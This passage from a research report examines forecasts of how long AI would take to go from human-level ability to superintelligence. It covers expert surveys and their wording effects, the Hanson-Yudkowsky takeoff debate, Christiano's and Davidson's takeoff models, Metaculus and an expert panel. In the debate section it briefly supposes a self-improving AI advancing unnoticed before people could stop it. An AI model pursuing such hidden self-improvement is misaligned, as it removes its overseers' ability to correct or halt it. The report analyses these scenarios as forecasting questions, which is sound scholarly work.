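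Opinion on the intelligence explosion argument is more divided than the median answer suggests. In 2016, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% put it at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. AI Impacts reports that 51% answered "about even" or higher in 2016 and 54% did in 2022, but these are majorities only if the undecided are included.

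Respondents could also accept the argument without expecting an explosion, because it claims only that feedback "could" make progress more than ten times faster in under five years, whereas the other questions were about what will happen. This may be why the typical respondent gave the argument roughly even odds but put only 20% on a tenfold speed-up within two years of HLMI. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it "substantial credence".

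The best evidence that dates shift for no obvious reason comes from researchers who answered twice. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, including some who had taken part in 2016. As a group, the repeat respondents moved their date for a 50% chance of HLMI from 2062 to 2076, although the sample was too small for the change to be statistically significant. First-time respondents gave answers similar to those from 2016.

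Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a journal version of the AI Impacts results in October 2025, but it covers the same 2022 and 2023 answers. Opinions from 2026 are available only from panels that question the same people repeatedly, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

### How the wording changes the answers

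AI Impacts used two versions of its question about when HLMI would arrive. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years would pass before the chance of HLMI reached each one. It gave the other half fixed periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. The answers differed in 2023, although both versions ask about the same beliefs and should produce the same curve. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

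The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the medians. When asked how long it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50%, people said 20 years, but when asked for the chance within 20 years, they said 30%.

The two groups disagreed more sharply about when all occupations would become automatable. The fixed-probability group put the chance at 10% within 40 years and 50% within 70, while the fixed-year group put it at 10% within 50 years.

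This affects the interval because AI Impacts asked about the aftermath of HLMI only with fixed years, the version that produces later dates. If the same factor of two applied, asking "how many years after HLMI?" would have shortened the interval from about 24 years to about 12. The factor might not apply, since the periods of two and 30 years differ from those in the HLMI question and people may think differently about a gap than about a date. But there is no good reason to treat 24 years as more accurate. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which version is better.

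The two-year answers may also depend on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events with their odds. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but their median of 10% for superintelligence within two years could still mean little more than that they thought it unlikely but possible.

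The other large effect comes from whether people were asked about tasks or occupations, which produced the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 answers. The gap was more than 60 years in all three waves, even though both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they point to differences between the two sets of questions. Only the version about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The version about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking through particular jobs may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. They also suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupations"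 but not "tasks".

If that last explanation is right, many respondents counted from the arrival of human-level thinking, despite the official definition of HLMI. Their interval would then be close to this report's first interval, from AGI to superintelligence, but it would also include the time needed to develop capable robots, because the end point covers "all professions".

The two sets of answers are also hard to reconcile. Someone who expects the last occupation to become automatable 69 years after the last task cannot also think it 60% likely that machines will be vastly better at all professions within 30 years. Individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, since each saw only some of the questions. But as a group they had no settled idea of what HLMI would be able to do, so it is hard to say what their interval measures.

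Adamczewski recommends combining the answers on tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 50% chance of full automation by 2073. He found that people cite the earlier date for tasks far more often than the later one for occupations. The combined forecast is a fairer summary of what researchers said, but it does not help estimate the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, because nobody asked how long after the automation of all occupations vastly better machines would arrive.

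### Do AI researchers know how to forecast?

One objection is that the respondents are experts in AI, not in prediction. Grace and colleagues raise it themselves, citing the political scientist Philip Tetlock, whose long-running study found that experts predicted political events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation did. The survey answers show signs of the same problem. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation counts made no clear difference, although one would expect them to matter more than where respondents had studied if the answers reflected expertise.

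Grace and colleagues reply that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and experts can use such trends. They add that the average of many guesses is often much better than a typical single guess. They are more cautious in the later paper, where they describe the answers as one piece of evidence to consider alongside trends, economic models and the views of professional forecasters. They still maintain that researchers are among the people best placed to guess because they are familiar with the technology.

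That is a reasonable defence of the dates, but a weaker one of the interval. Researchers have watched AI improve for years under human direction, and most say it sped up during their careers. They have not seen AI improve after overtaking people, so they have no trend to extend. Averaging their answers cancels errors in different directions, but it doesn't correct for a question format that pushes everyone towards later answers.

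In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that enthusiasts and campaigners did not dominate the sample. But it also means that most answers about what follows HLMI were probably quick guesses, given partway through a 16-minute questionnaire.

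## 2008 to 2023: the dispute over fast and slow takeoff and the first growth models

Outside the surveys, a small group of writers had been arguing since 2008 about what would follow human-level AI. Their dispute produced the vocabulary and the first detailed models of takeoff. They used "takeoff" both for the run-up to AGI, when AI is already useful enough to change the economy, and for the first interval, from AGI to superintelligence.

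### Hanson against Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticised Yudkowsky's 1996 scenario, debated him at length in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. They agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact, but disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. In a summary in the book of the debate, Kaj Sotala reports that Hanson put the probability of this below 1% and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

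Yudkowsky argued that at some point an AI would become able to keep improving itself, with each gain leading to further gains until it neared the limits of its hardware. He called this process "FOOM" and thought that, if it happened at all, it would seem fast to people because it would run at a computer's pace. A two-gigahertz processor performs about $10^{15}$ sequential steps in a week and about $10^{19}$ in a century, a range he called a narrow window. Most later estimates still fall between a week and a century, because AI research also depends on things that take weeks or years, such as training runs and new chips.

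Yudkowsky said that a FOOM lasting two years, rather than a week, would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secret for two years would be difficult but not unprecedented.

Hanson argued from economic history that the growth rate of the world's overall capacity had jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times in the last few million years, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In his view, an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be one more new factor, and dozens of earlier ones had caused no such jump.

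Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about diminishing returns. Yudkowsky saw so many flaws in human thinking that he expected cutting out the wasted effort alone to speed up the mental work of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson answered that people can notice a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as when they see that a car's bumper is too heavy.

Both men generalised from a handful of events, so neither argument helps much in estimating the length of the interval. Hanson also expected change that was fast by ordinary standards. He expected the first human-level machines to be scanned human brains running as software, and he thought the world economy would then double every one to twelve months. The dispute was at least as much about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world as about how long the process would take.

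### Returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) restated the problem as one of investment, asking how much extra ability an AI gains, and how soon, when it uses its ability to improve itself. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Whether a reactor's chain reaction grows depends on $k$, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

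The timing of the neutrons mattered as much as $k$. The Chicago reactor had a $k$ of 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without those late neutrons, $k$ would have been below 1, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived. It doubled every two minutes, but with the same $k$ from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

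For an AI, rewriting software or renting more computers brings quick gains, while building chip factories brings late ones. Two AIs with the same return on their effort could therefore take very different times to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky described three cases:

| Return on self-improvement | Yudkowsky's name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Each round of improvement adds less, and progress stalls |
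| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AIs gradually speed up the world economy, and no single AI dominates |
| Well above 1, with quick gains | Explosion | One AI far outstrips people before it needs new factories |

Self-improvement fizzles if gains grow only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI puts a million units of work into improving itself and gains six, the base-10 logarithm of a million. Adding those six units to the work raises the gain to only about 6.000003, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky described the middle case as roughly Hanson's view and held the third himself.

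His main evidence was human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, even though it is a very inefficient way to design things. He admitted that this was oversimplified and hard to quantify. It is some evidence that returns had not collapsed by the time brains reached human size, but it can't show what happens to them between human-level AI and superintelligence.

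Yudkowsky also gave two reasons for distrusting Hanson's growth trends. People could never reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, so a trend from their history may not hold for researchers who can. Forecasters also disagree about which history to use for comparison, as when Kurzweil chose the progress of computer chips and Hanson farming and industry. These objections are fair, but they don't provide an estimate of their own. Yudkowsky said that the period of self-improvement before superintelligence could last anywhere from seconds to years.

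Bostrom put the same question as a ratio in *Superintelligence*:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ (optimization power) is the amount of skilled effort going into improving it, and $R$ (recalcitrance) is how strongly it resists improvement. Once the AI does most of the work on itself, $O$ rises with $I$. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If $R$ rises in step with $I$, growth is only linear. If $R$ falls as $I$ rises, $I$ can reach infinity in a finite time, as in Solomonoff's equation. The formula sets out the disagreement clearly, but nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance in advance.

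Bostrom sorted takeoffs from human-level AI to superintelligence into three classes. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. The one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* is moderate by this standard, though most people now call it fast.

### Christiano's test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*, that revived some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. He proposed a test based on world output, the total value of everything the world produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent rate, output takes more than 23 years to double.

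Christiano's test measures how much AI changes the economy before the most powerful systems arrive, not the time from AGI to superintelligence. Takeoff could be slow by this test even if superintelligence followed AGI within months.

His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world and produce growth almost as fast as the better one would. On this view, a "slow" takeoff means that AI has a larger impact sooner.

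Yudkowsky called this reasoning invalid in a commentary published as part of a conversation between him and Christiano (2021). Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, he wrote, but nothing like 10% of the impact. Christiano had anticipated the example, arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI companies will try to make each system as useful as they can, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this difference between the two cases was no reason to expect AI to be the smooth one. That seems right, but if the two cases differ, one jump in the history of brains is also weak evidence for a jump in AI.

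His other objection concerned adoption. He pointed out that designing a vaccine now takes about a day and that most of the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Better AI may therefore not raise world output above its old trend until some system is powerful enough to get around such obstacles. If so, takeoff would count as fast under the test even if the technology had improved gradually.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI's share of the economy might be tiny until shortly before it takes over, and that growth would then seem to come from nowhere. A commenter replied with an example in which AI output adds to human output, set at 1, and triples every year. The economy first doubles in one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that jump began, AI output was 1/81. The total therefore rose from about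 1.01 to 2 over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest of a doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling starts.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, takeoff is fast. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 1/8 to 10/8 of the rest of the economy's output. Over the previous four years, AI had added only about an eighth to the total, so the one-year doubling comes before any four-year doubling. On these assumptions, the line between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a tripling of AI output each year.

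To see whether growth had ever jumped like this before, Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of past world output. He looked for times when output doubled over some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. One period, beginning in 1300, nearly qualified. Output doubled over the next 300 years but had not doubled over the previous 1,200. However, output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery. Output estimates that old are also very rough.

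The two camps were closer than their labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of slow takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance. He and Yudkowsky also struggled to find near-term events they disagreed about. One they did find was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, while Christiano started below 4% and settled on 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it concerns the pace of progress before AGI.

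### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued that the gap between a dull person and a genius is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If they are right, AI should cross it quickly. AI Impacts tested this on particular tasks by measuring how long programs had taken to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the best human.

Programs took about 50 years to pass through the range of human skill in chess, more than 30 in Go, and decades in checkers. Progress in image recognition was much faster. On ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, the best program of 2012 made about three times as many errors as a practised person, and by 2015 programs made fewer errors than a practised person.

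Tom Davidson discusses the slow cases in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy because they challenge any forecast that AI will cross the human range in most valuable tasks within ten years. He suggests reasons why AI took so long to cross that range in games. Much of the work used hand-written programs, which improved more slowly than the machine learning that replaced them. Investment grew slowly, and no AI was helping with the research. The time taken also depends heavily on the starting point. The range from beginner to champion is far wider than the range among professionals, which AI crossed much more quickly. The professional range is the relevant one for a forecast about replacing paid workers.

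These explanations are plausible, but he offers them as possibilities and doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed. General ability is also harder to place on a scale than skill at chess. AI has been far ahead of people at arithmetic for decades and is still behind them at other tasks. Because it overtakes people at different tasks in different years, it could take much longer to pass them at everything than at any one task.

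Where these records fit depends on the definition of AGI. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching a median person, so the first interval includes crossing the upper half of the human range. The AI Futures Project defines it as matching top experts, so that crossing is over before the interval begins, and the better comparison is what happened after a program beat the best player. Chess programs took about a decade to go from beating the world champion to being out of human players' reach. The comparable step in Go took less than two years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016, and by October 2017 its successor AlphaGo Zero had beaten that version 100 games to none.

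### Davidson's model of the run-up to AGI

Davidson built the first detailed simulation of takeoff. He estimated a distance and a speed, then divided the distance by the speed. His median was three years for the run-up to AGI, from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks.

He measures the distance in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, each operation counts as ten. For the largest training run,

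$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

Software here means the efficiency of the training algorithms. The model assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better ideas only reduce that amount. Davidson's median guess was $10^{36}$ operations. The largest training run he cites had used about $3 \times 10^{24}$.

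Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of tasks, but he found anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. The evidence is thin and conflicting. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might close the gap, which would make the gap about five orders of magnitude.

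Evidence from human brains suggests a smaller gap. A 10% bigger brain is associated with roughly five extra IQ points. If this relationship is extended "heroically", as he puts it, a brain ten times as big would have 120 extra points. A model ten times as big might need 100 times as much training compute, which implies a gap of only two orders of magnitude. But this treats intelligence as a single scale. An AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others could automate 20% of work long before it could do the rest, which makes the gap wider.

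**The speed without help from AI.** Davidson expected investment to surge once companies and governments saw what AI was worth. At first, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year, partly because developers could put a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Once they could no longer increase that share, growth would fall to about two and a half times a year. Growth would average half an order of magnitude a year over the whole gap, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take eight years.

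**The speed with help from AI.** As AI takes over research tasks, people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If AI automates a share $a$ of the tasks, and only keeps up with people on those, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

In Davidson's model, automating half the tasks multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The lower figure in each range is one divided by the share of tasks not automated. The upper figure is the cube of the lower one, and assumes unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks and Davidson's best guess for the strength of bottlenecks.

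A simple calculation shows how much time this saves. Let $x$ be the share of the work that AI cannot yet do, and suppose progress runs at a speed of $1/x$. Going from $x = 0.8$ to zero then takes

$$\int_0^{0.8} x\,dx = 0.32$$

units of time. At a constant speed of 1 it would take 0.8, which is 2.5 times as long. The full simulation gave about the same speed-up. Davidson's estimate changed as he added each part of the model:

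| What the calculation includes | Time from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple version | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| AI automation of research and the economy | 5 years |
| Random sampling of uncertain inputs, which shrinks the typical gap to about 2,000-fold | 4 years |
| The possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 years |

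Davidson then adjusted the results by judgment. He raised the chance of a takeoff under one year by about ten percentage points, because AI progress might come in jumps that the model cannot represent. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, to allow for delays in putting AI to work and in moving people to new tasks. He put the chance of takeoff taking less than a year at about 25%, and less than five years at about 60%. He described his probabilities as "still massively in flux".

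The most influential input was the amount of computation AGI requires. Davidson acknowledged that his median of $10^{36}$ operations was high compared with some other people's. When he lowered it to about $10^{31}$, the median run-up fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. If AGI is easier to build, the gap between it and weaker AI can be smaller, and developers still have room to expand their training runs quickly.

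The model also supports part of Christiano's claim that slow takeoff means earlier impact. If the difficulty of AGI is held fixed, a wider gap means that useful AI arrives earlier and helps with research for longer, so AGI itself comes sooner. Yudkowsky objected that the difficulty is not fixed. Someone who expects a slow takeoff may also think that AGI is harder to build, and so expect everything to happen later.

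### His estimate for AGI to superintelligence

Davidson estimated the time from AGI to superintelligence separately and more briefly. His best guess was less than a year, assuming that people do not deliberately slow the process down. He defined AGI as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and superintelligence as AI that far surpasses people at nearly all of them.

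Davidson started from the premise that human researchers alone were doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms about once a year. By the time AGI exists, developers could run enough copies of it to increase the thinking that goes into software research more than tenfold. The copies would need no sleep and might think much faster than people, so he expected the first doubling after AGI to take a month or less. Chip design and production would also be speeding up, because AI would have been automating that work for years.

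This estimate is weaker than the one for the run-up. It gives a rate of progress but has no equivalent of the 10,000-fold gap, so it doesn't show how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. It also uses a more optimistic rate than the main model, where Davidson assumed that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency only every two and a half years, which he called conservative. At that rate, a tenfold speed-up would make the first doubling take three months. Four doublings at that pace would give a sixteenfold gain in a year, and the gain would be larger only if progress kept accelerating.

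### Bottlenecks and harder ideas

One objection to both estimates is that research needs more than thinking. AI researchers have to run experiments on a limited supply of chips, and a large training run can take months no matter how clever its designers are. The model partly accounts for this. It assigns a fixed share of hardware research to equipment that neither people nor AI can replace, and it treats computing power for experiments the same way in software research.

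Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise total economic output only about sixfold. The difference matters for the second interval, from superintelligence to machines that surpass living things, because making physical goods depends on equipment far more than research does. But he considered his evidence for these limits only weakly relevant, and the model leaves out some other limits, such as the supply of training data. He replied that software progress might well run into such barriers, but that he still expected superintelligence within a year of human-level AI.

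The other main objection is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping the density of computer chips doubling on schedule took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. If AI research is like that, just maintaining the same pace of progress might take more and more AI researchers.

Davidson's model assumes that ideas get harder to find. He fitted it to past spending and found that each doubling of cumulative hardware research had produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. For software, the figure was about 1.25. At that rate, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 74% more research than the one before ($2^{1/1.25} \approx 1.74$).

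Progress can still accelerate under those conditions, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, the workforce grows by 100% while the work needed for the next doubling grows by 74%, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. This is the central idea of the later models of AI improving its own software. The margin is small, and the historical data behind the 1.25 are shaky, as Davidson says. A figure below 1 would make each doubling take longer than the last. Doubling the number of researchers also speeds up research by less than a factor of two, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Davidson put the chance at about 65% that software progress would accelerate by itself for a time on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

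He was less satisfied with his treatment of investment. The model assumes that spending rises at set rates once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential, regardless of whether the spending would be profitable. GATE, a successor that the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, instead calculates how much investment in chips, AI research and other capital would be worthwhile, given the expected returns from automation. It traces the effects of that investment on economic growth, effective compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, but it stops at full automation and gives no estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence.

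## 2020 to 2026: the running estimates of forecasters, expert panels and company heads

Davidson gave his figures once, in 2023. Forecasting sites keep a question open for years and let people revise their answers, and some researchers survey the same panel every few months. Both methods can show how opinion changes as AI improves.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that lets anyone enter a forecast and publishes the median of its users' answers. Two of its questions concern the time from an early form of AGI to superintelligence. Barnett (2020), in *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Another user, casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked about superintelligent AI in general.

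Both intervals start with the first "weakly general" AI. Anthony (2020) had already asked users to predict when it would arrive, in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) describes the four tests it has to pass. A single system, not four programs stitched together, must pass a Turing test, do well on a set of language puzzles, score at least 600 on the mathematics section of the SAT (the American university entrance exam), and play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is a low bar for AGI, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs.

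The end point in the second question is an AI that can do any task people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. The tasks include professional sport, cooking, psychotherapy and Nobel-level science. The AI may design specialised helpers, such as one robot for football and another for surgery, and it has seven days to acquire any ability it lacks. "Widespread media and historical consensus" determines whether this has happened.

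So the question does not match the first interval, from AGI to superintelligence, very well. Its starting point is well before AGI. Its end point only requires AI to equal the best people at thinking, which is closer to TED-AI than to ASI, but also requires it to equal them at physical work, which ASI does not.

The table gives medians, with the middle half of each forecast in brackets. The last two columns give median dates for weakly general AI and for a stricter "general AI" that also needs robotic skills.

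| Date | Months to superintelligent AI | Months to superintelligent oracle | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 42.2 (12.1–141.6) | 19.7 (4.5–119.1) | Sept.–Oct. 2027 | – |
| Early 2025 | – | 19.1 (5.0–97.8) | – | – |
| July 2025 | 29.9 (8.2–120) | – | – | – |
| October 2025 | 32.8 (9.5–135) | 22.4 (5.0–159) | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | – | April 2028 | August 2032 |
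| July 2026 | 28.1 (8.5–117) | – | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median forecast of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence fell by a third in under two years, mostly before July 2025. That drop is small compared with the spread of the forecast, whose middle half still ran from about eight months to nearly ten years in July 2026.

Forecasters as a group became more open to a very short interval without ruling out a very long one. In November 2024, the 283 people who had answered casens's Metaculus question gave a 10.7% chance to a wait of more than 50 years. By July 2025, with 320 forecasters, that figure was 12.1%, although the median wait had dropped by a year.

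The median forecasts put an oracle sooner than an AI that can also play football, as one would expect, since an oracle needs no body. In November 2024 the 231 people answering Barnett expected the oracle 22 months sooner, and by October 2025 the difference was about ten months. This difference may not measure the extra time needed for physical skill, which would be useful for estimating the second interval, from superintelligence to machines that surpass living things. The reason for doubt is that the upper ends of the ranges are in the opposite order. In October 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that the wait would exceed 159 months for an oracle, and a 25% chance that it would exceed 135 months for an AI that can do everything. The mismatch may be because different people answered the two questions, 240 in one case and 332 in the other.

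Forecasters also have little reason to update their answers. If superintelligence does not arrive, the casens question stays open until 2150, and Metaculus has until 2200 to settle it.

### A starting line that AI has nearly crossed

In February 2021, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2036. By late 2022 their median was 2028. Since November 2024 it has mostly stayed in the autumn of 2027, while AI has kept improving.

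Current AI should pass most of the four tests easily. Models that solve open problems in mathematics can handle a school exam, and in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. The remaining obstacles are mostly in the rules. The system must have been trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, and AI companies seldom disclose their training data. A commenter on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, doubted that any company would exclude SAT questions from training just to satisfy Metaculus. Somebody also has to stage a Turing test with well-informed judges. Those judges could expose a commercial model by asking it to break its terms of service.

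This affects the interval, which is the difference between two dates. If superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and a system passes the tests in September 2027, the interval is 28 months. Delaying the Turing test until September 2028 would shorten it to 16 months, even if AI developed in the same way.

The median dates show that the starting date does move for reasons other than the pace of AI progress. Between October 2025 and March 2026, according to figures the Longterm Wiki recorded, the median for weak AGI moved six months later while the median for general AI moved ten months earlier. Forecasters had probably become less sure that anyone would run the tests, since they are unlikely to have thought that progress was slowing towards the easier milestone and speeding up towards the harder one.

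From November 2024 to July 2026, however, the weak AGI date moved by only about a month. The gap therefore probably fell from 42 months to 28 because forecasters changed their minds about superintelligence, or because different people were answering, and not because the weak AGI date moved.

The dates for general AI raise another doubt. Superintelligence in this sense cannot come before general AI, because an AI that could do every human task would also count as general AI. But in July 2026 the median date for general AI was 38 months after the median for weak AGI, while the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence was 28 months. The figures may still be compatible, because medians cannot simply be added and both forecasts have long tails. An earlier set of forecasts was harder to reconcile, with 11 years between the dates for weak and general AI but only about ten months from the first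 AGI to superintelligence. Either way, much of the 28 months probably falls before AGI in any demanding sense, which would leave little time between human-level AI and superintelligence.

Manifold has a question on the same interval without the four tests. Its users vote every month on whether weak AGI exists, and the question is whether they will declare superintelligence within six months of declaring AGI. The poll doesn't define AGI, and a third of voters already thought weak AGI existed when the question opened. Voting avoids relying on a test that nobody runs, but the length of the interval then depends on how quickly people change what they mean by AGI.

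### An expert panel that dates AGI but not the interval

For its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions every month to AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also questions members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events.

Its fourth wave, in November and December 2025, came closest to the subject. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* explains, the aim was to learn about the mechanism by which AI that improves AI might cause an explosion of capabilities. The published results concern things such an explosion would affect:

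- **Coding:** on the hard problems of a programming benchmark, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.
- **Hiring:** the median expert expected people with up to a year's experience to make up about 7% of new hires at the top technology companies in 2040, as they did in 2025.
- **Company value:** the median expert expected leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million.
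- **Tiny companies:** the median expert gave even odds that by the end of 2032 at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would have reported valuations of $10 billion or more.

All but the last of these forecasts describe a world changing at roughly its usual speed. A company with access to superintelligent AI would have little reason to keep hiring beginners at the old rate, so the typical expert seems either not to have expected superintelligence by 2040 or not to have connected the two questions.

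The coding forecast proved too low almost immediately. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected five years later. It solved only five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky answers would change the score noticeably, but the best earlier models had solved one each.

In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the institute asked directly about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was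 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. To include it, one has to find the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because

$$0.80 \times 0.625 = 0.50$$

A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 gives a date of about 2057. The median forecast made in the same year by Metaculus users, whose definition also included robotics, was 2030.

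The institute reports no question in either wave about the time from AGI to superintelligence. The nearest substitute is a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 10 to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 10 an 11% chance. Their answers on AGI imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). If AI can reach level 10 only after AGI, it does so by 2040 in roughly half of the cases where AGI comes by 2039. That would suggest that many experts expect an interval of years, not decades. The calculation is rough because it compares an average with a product of medians, and because level 10 describes AI's impact rather than its intelligence.

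The panel's opinions have changed slowly. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' mean answer to the question about AI's importance rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These means cover the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the question both times.

### The question about other people's answers

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid progress" scenario, which is close to superintelligence, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% probability.

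*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the survey asked respondents to predict the panel's future answers, not to give probabilities. They estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A forecaster who was 51% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a scenario would answer "30%", and so would one who was 99% sure. The post compared this to an election forecast, where a candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

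One of the report's authors defended the method, arguing that the institute can reward accurate answers only if a question is eventually settled, and that a panel vote is one way to settle a vague one. The defence works under some conditions. If the panel is sure to be unanimous in 2030, the share choosing "rapid" will be either 0 or 100%, so someone who thinks rapid progress 23% likely should expect a share of 23% on average. But if the panel is likely to be split, a forecaster could be certain that the share will be 23% without thinking rapid progress 23% likely. Even with a unanimous panel, the forecast share would not match the probability if people gave their single best guess instead of an average over the possible outcomes.

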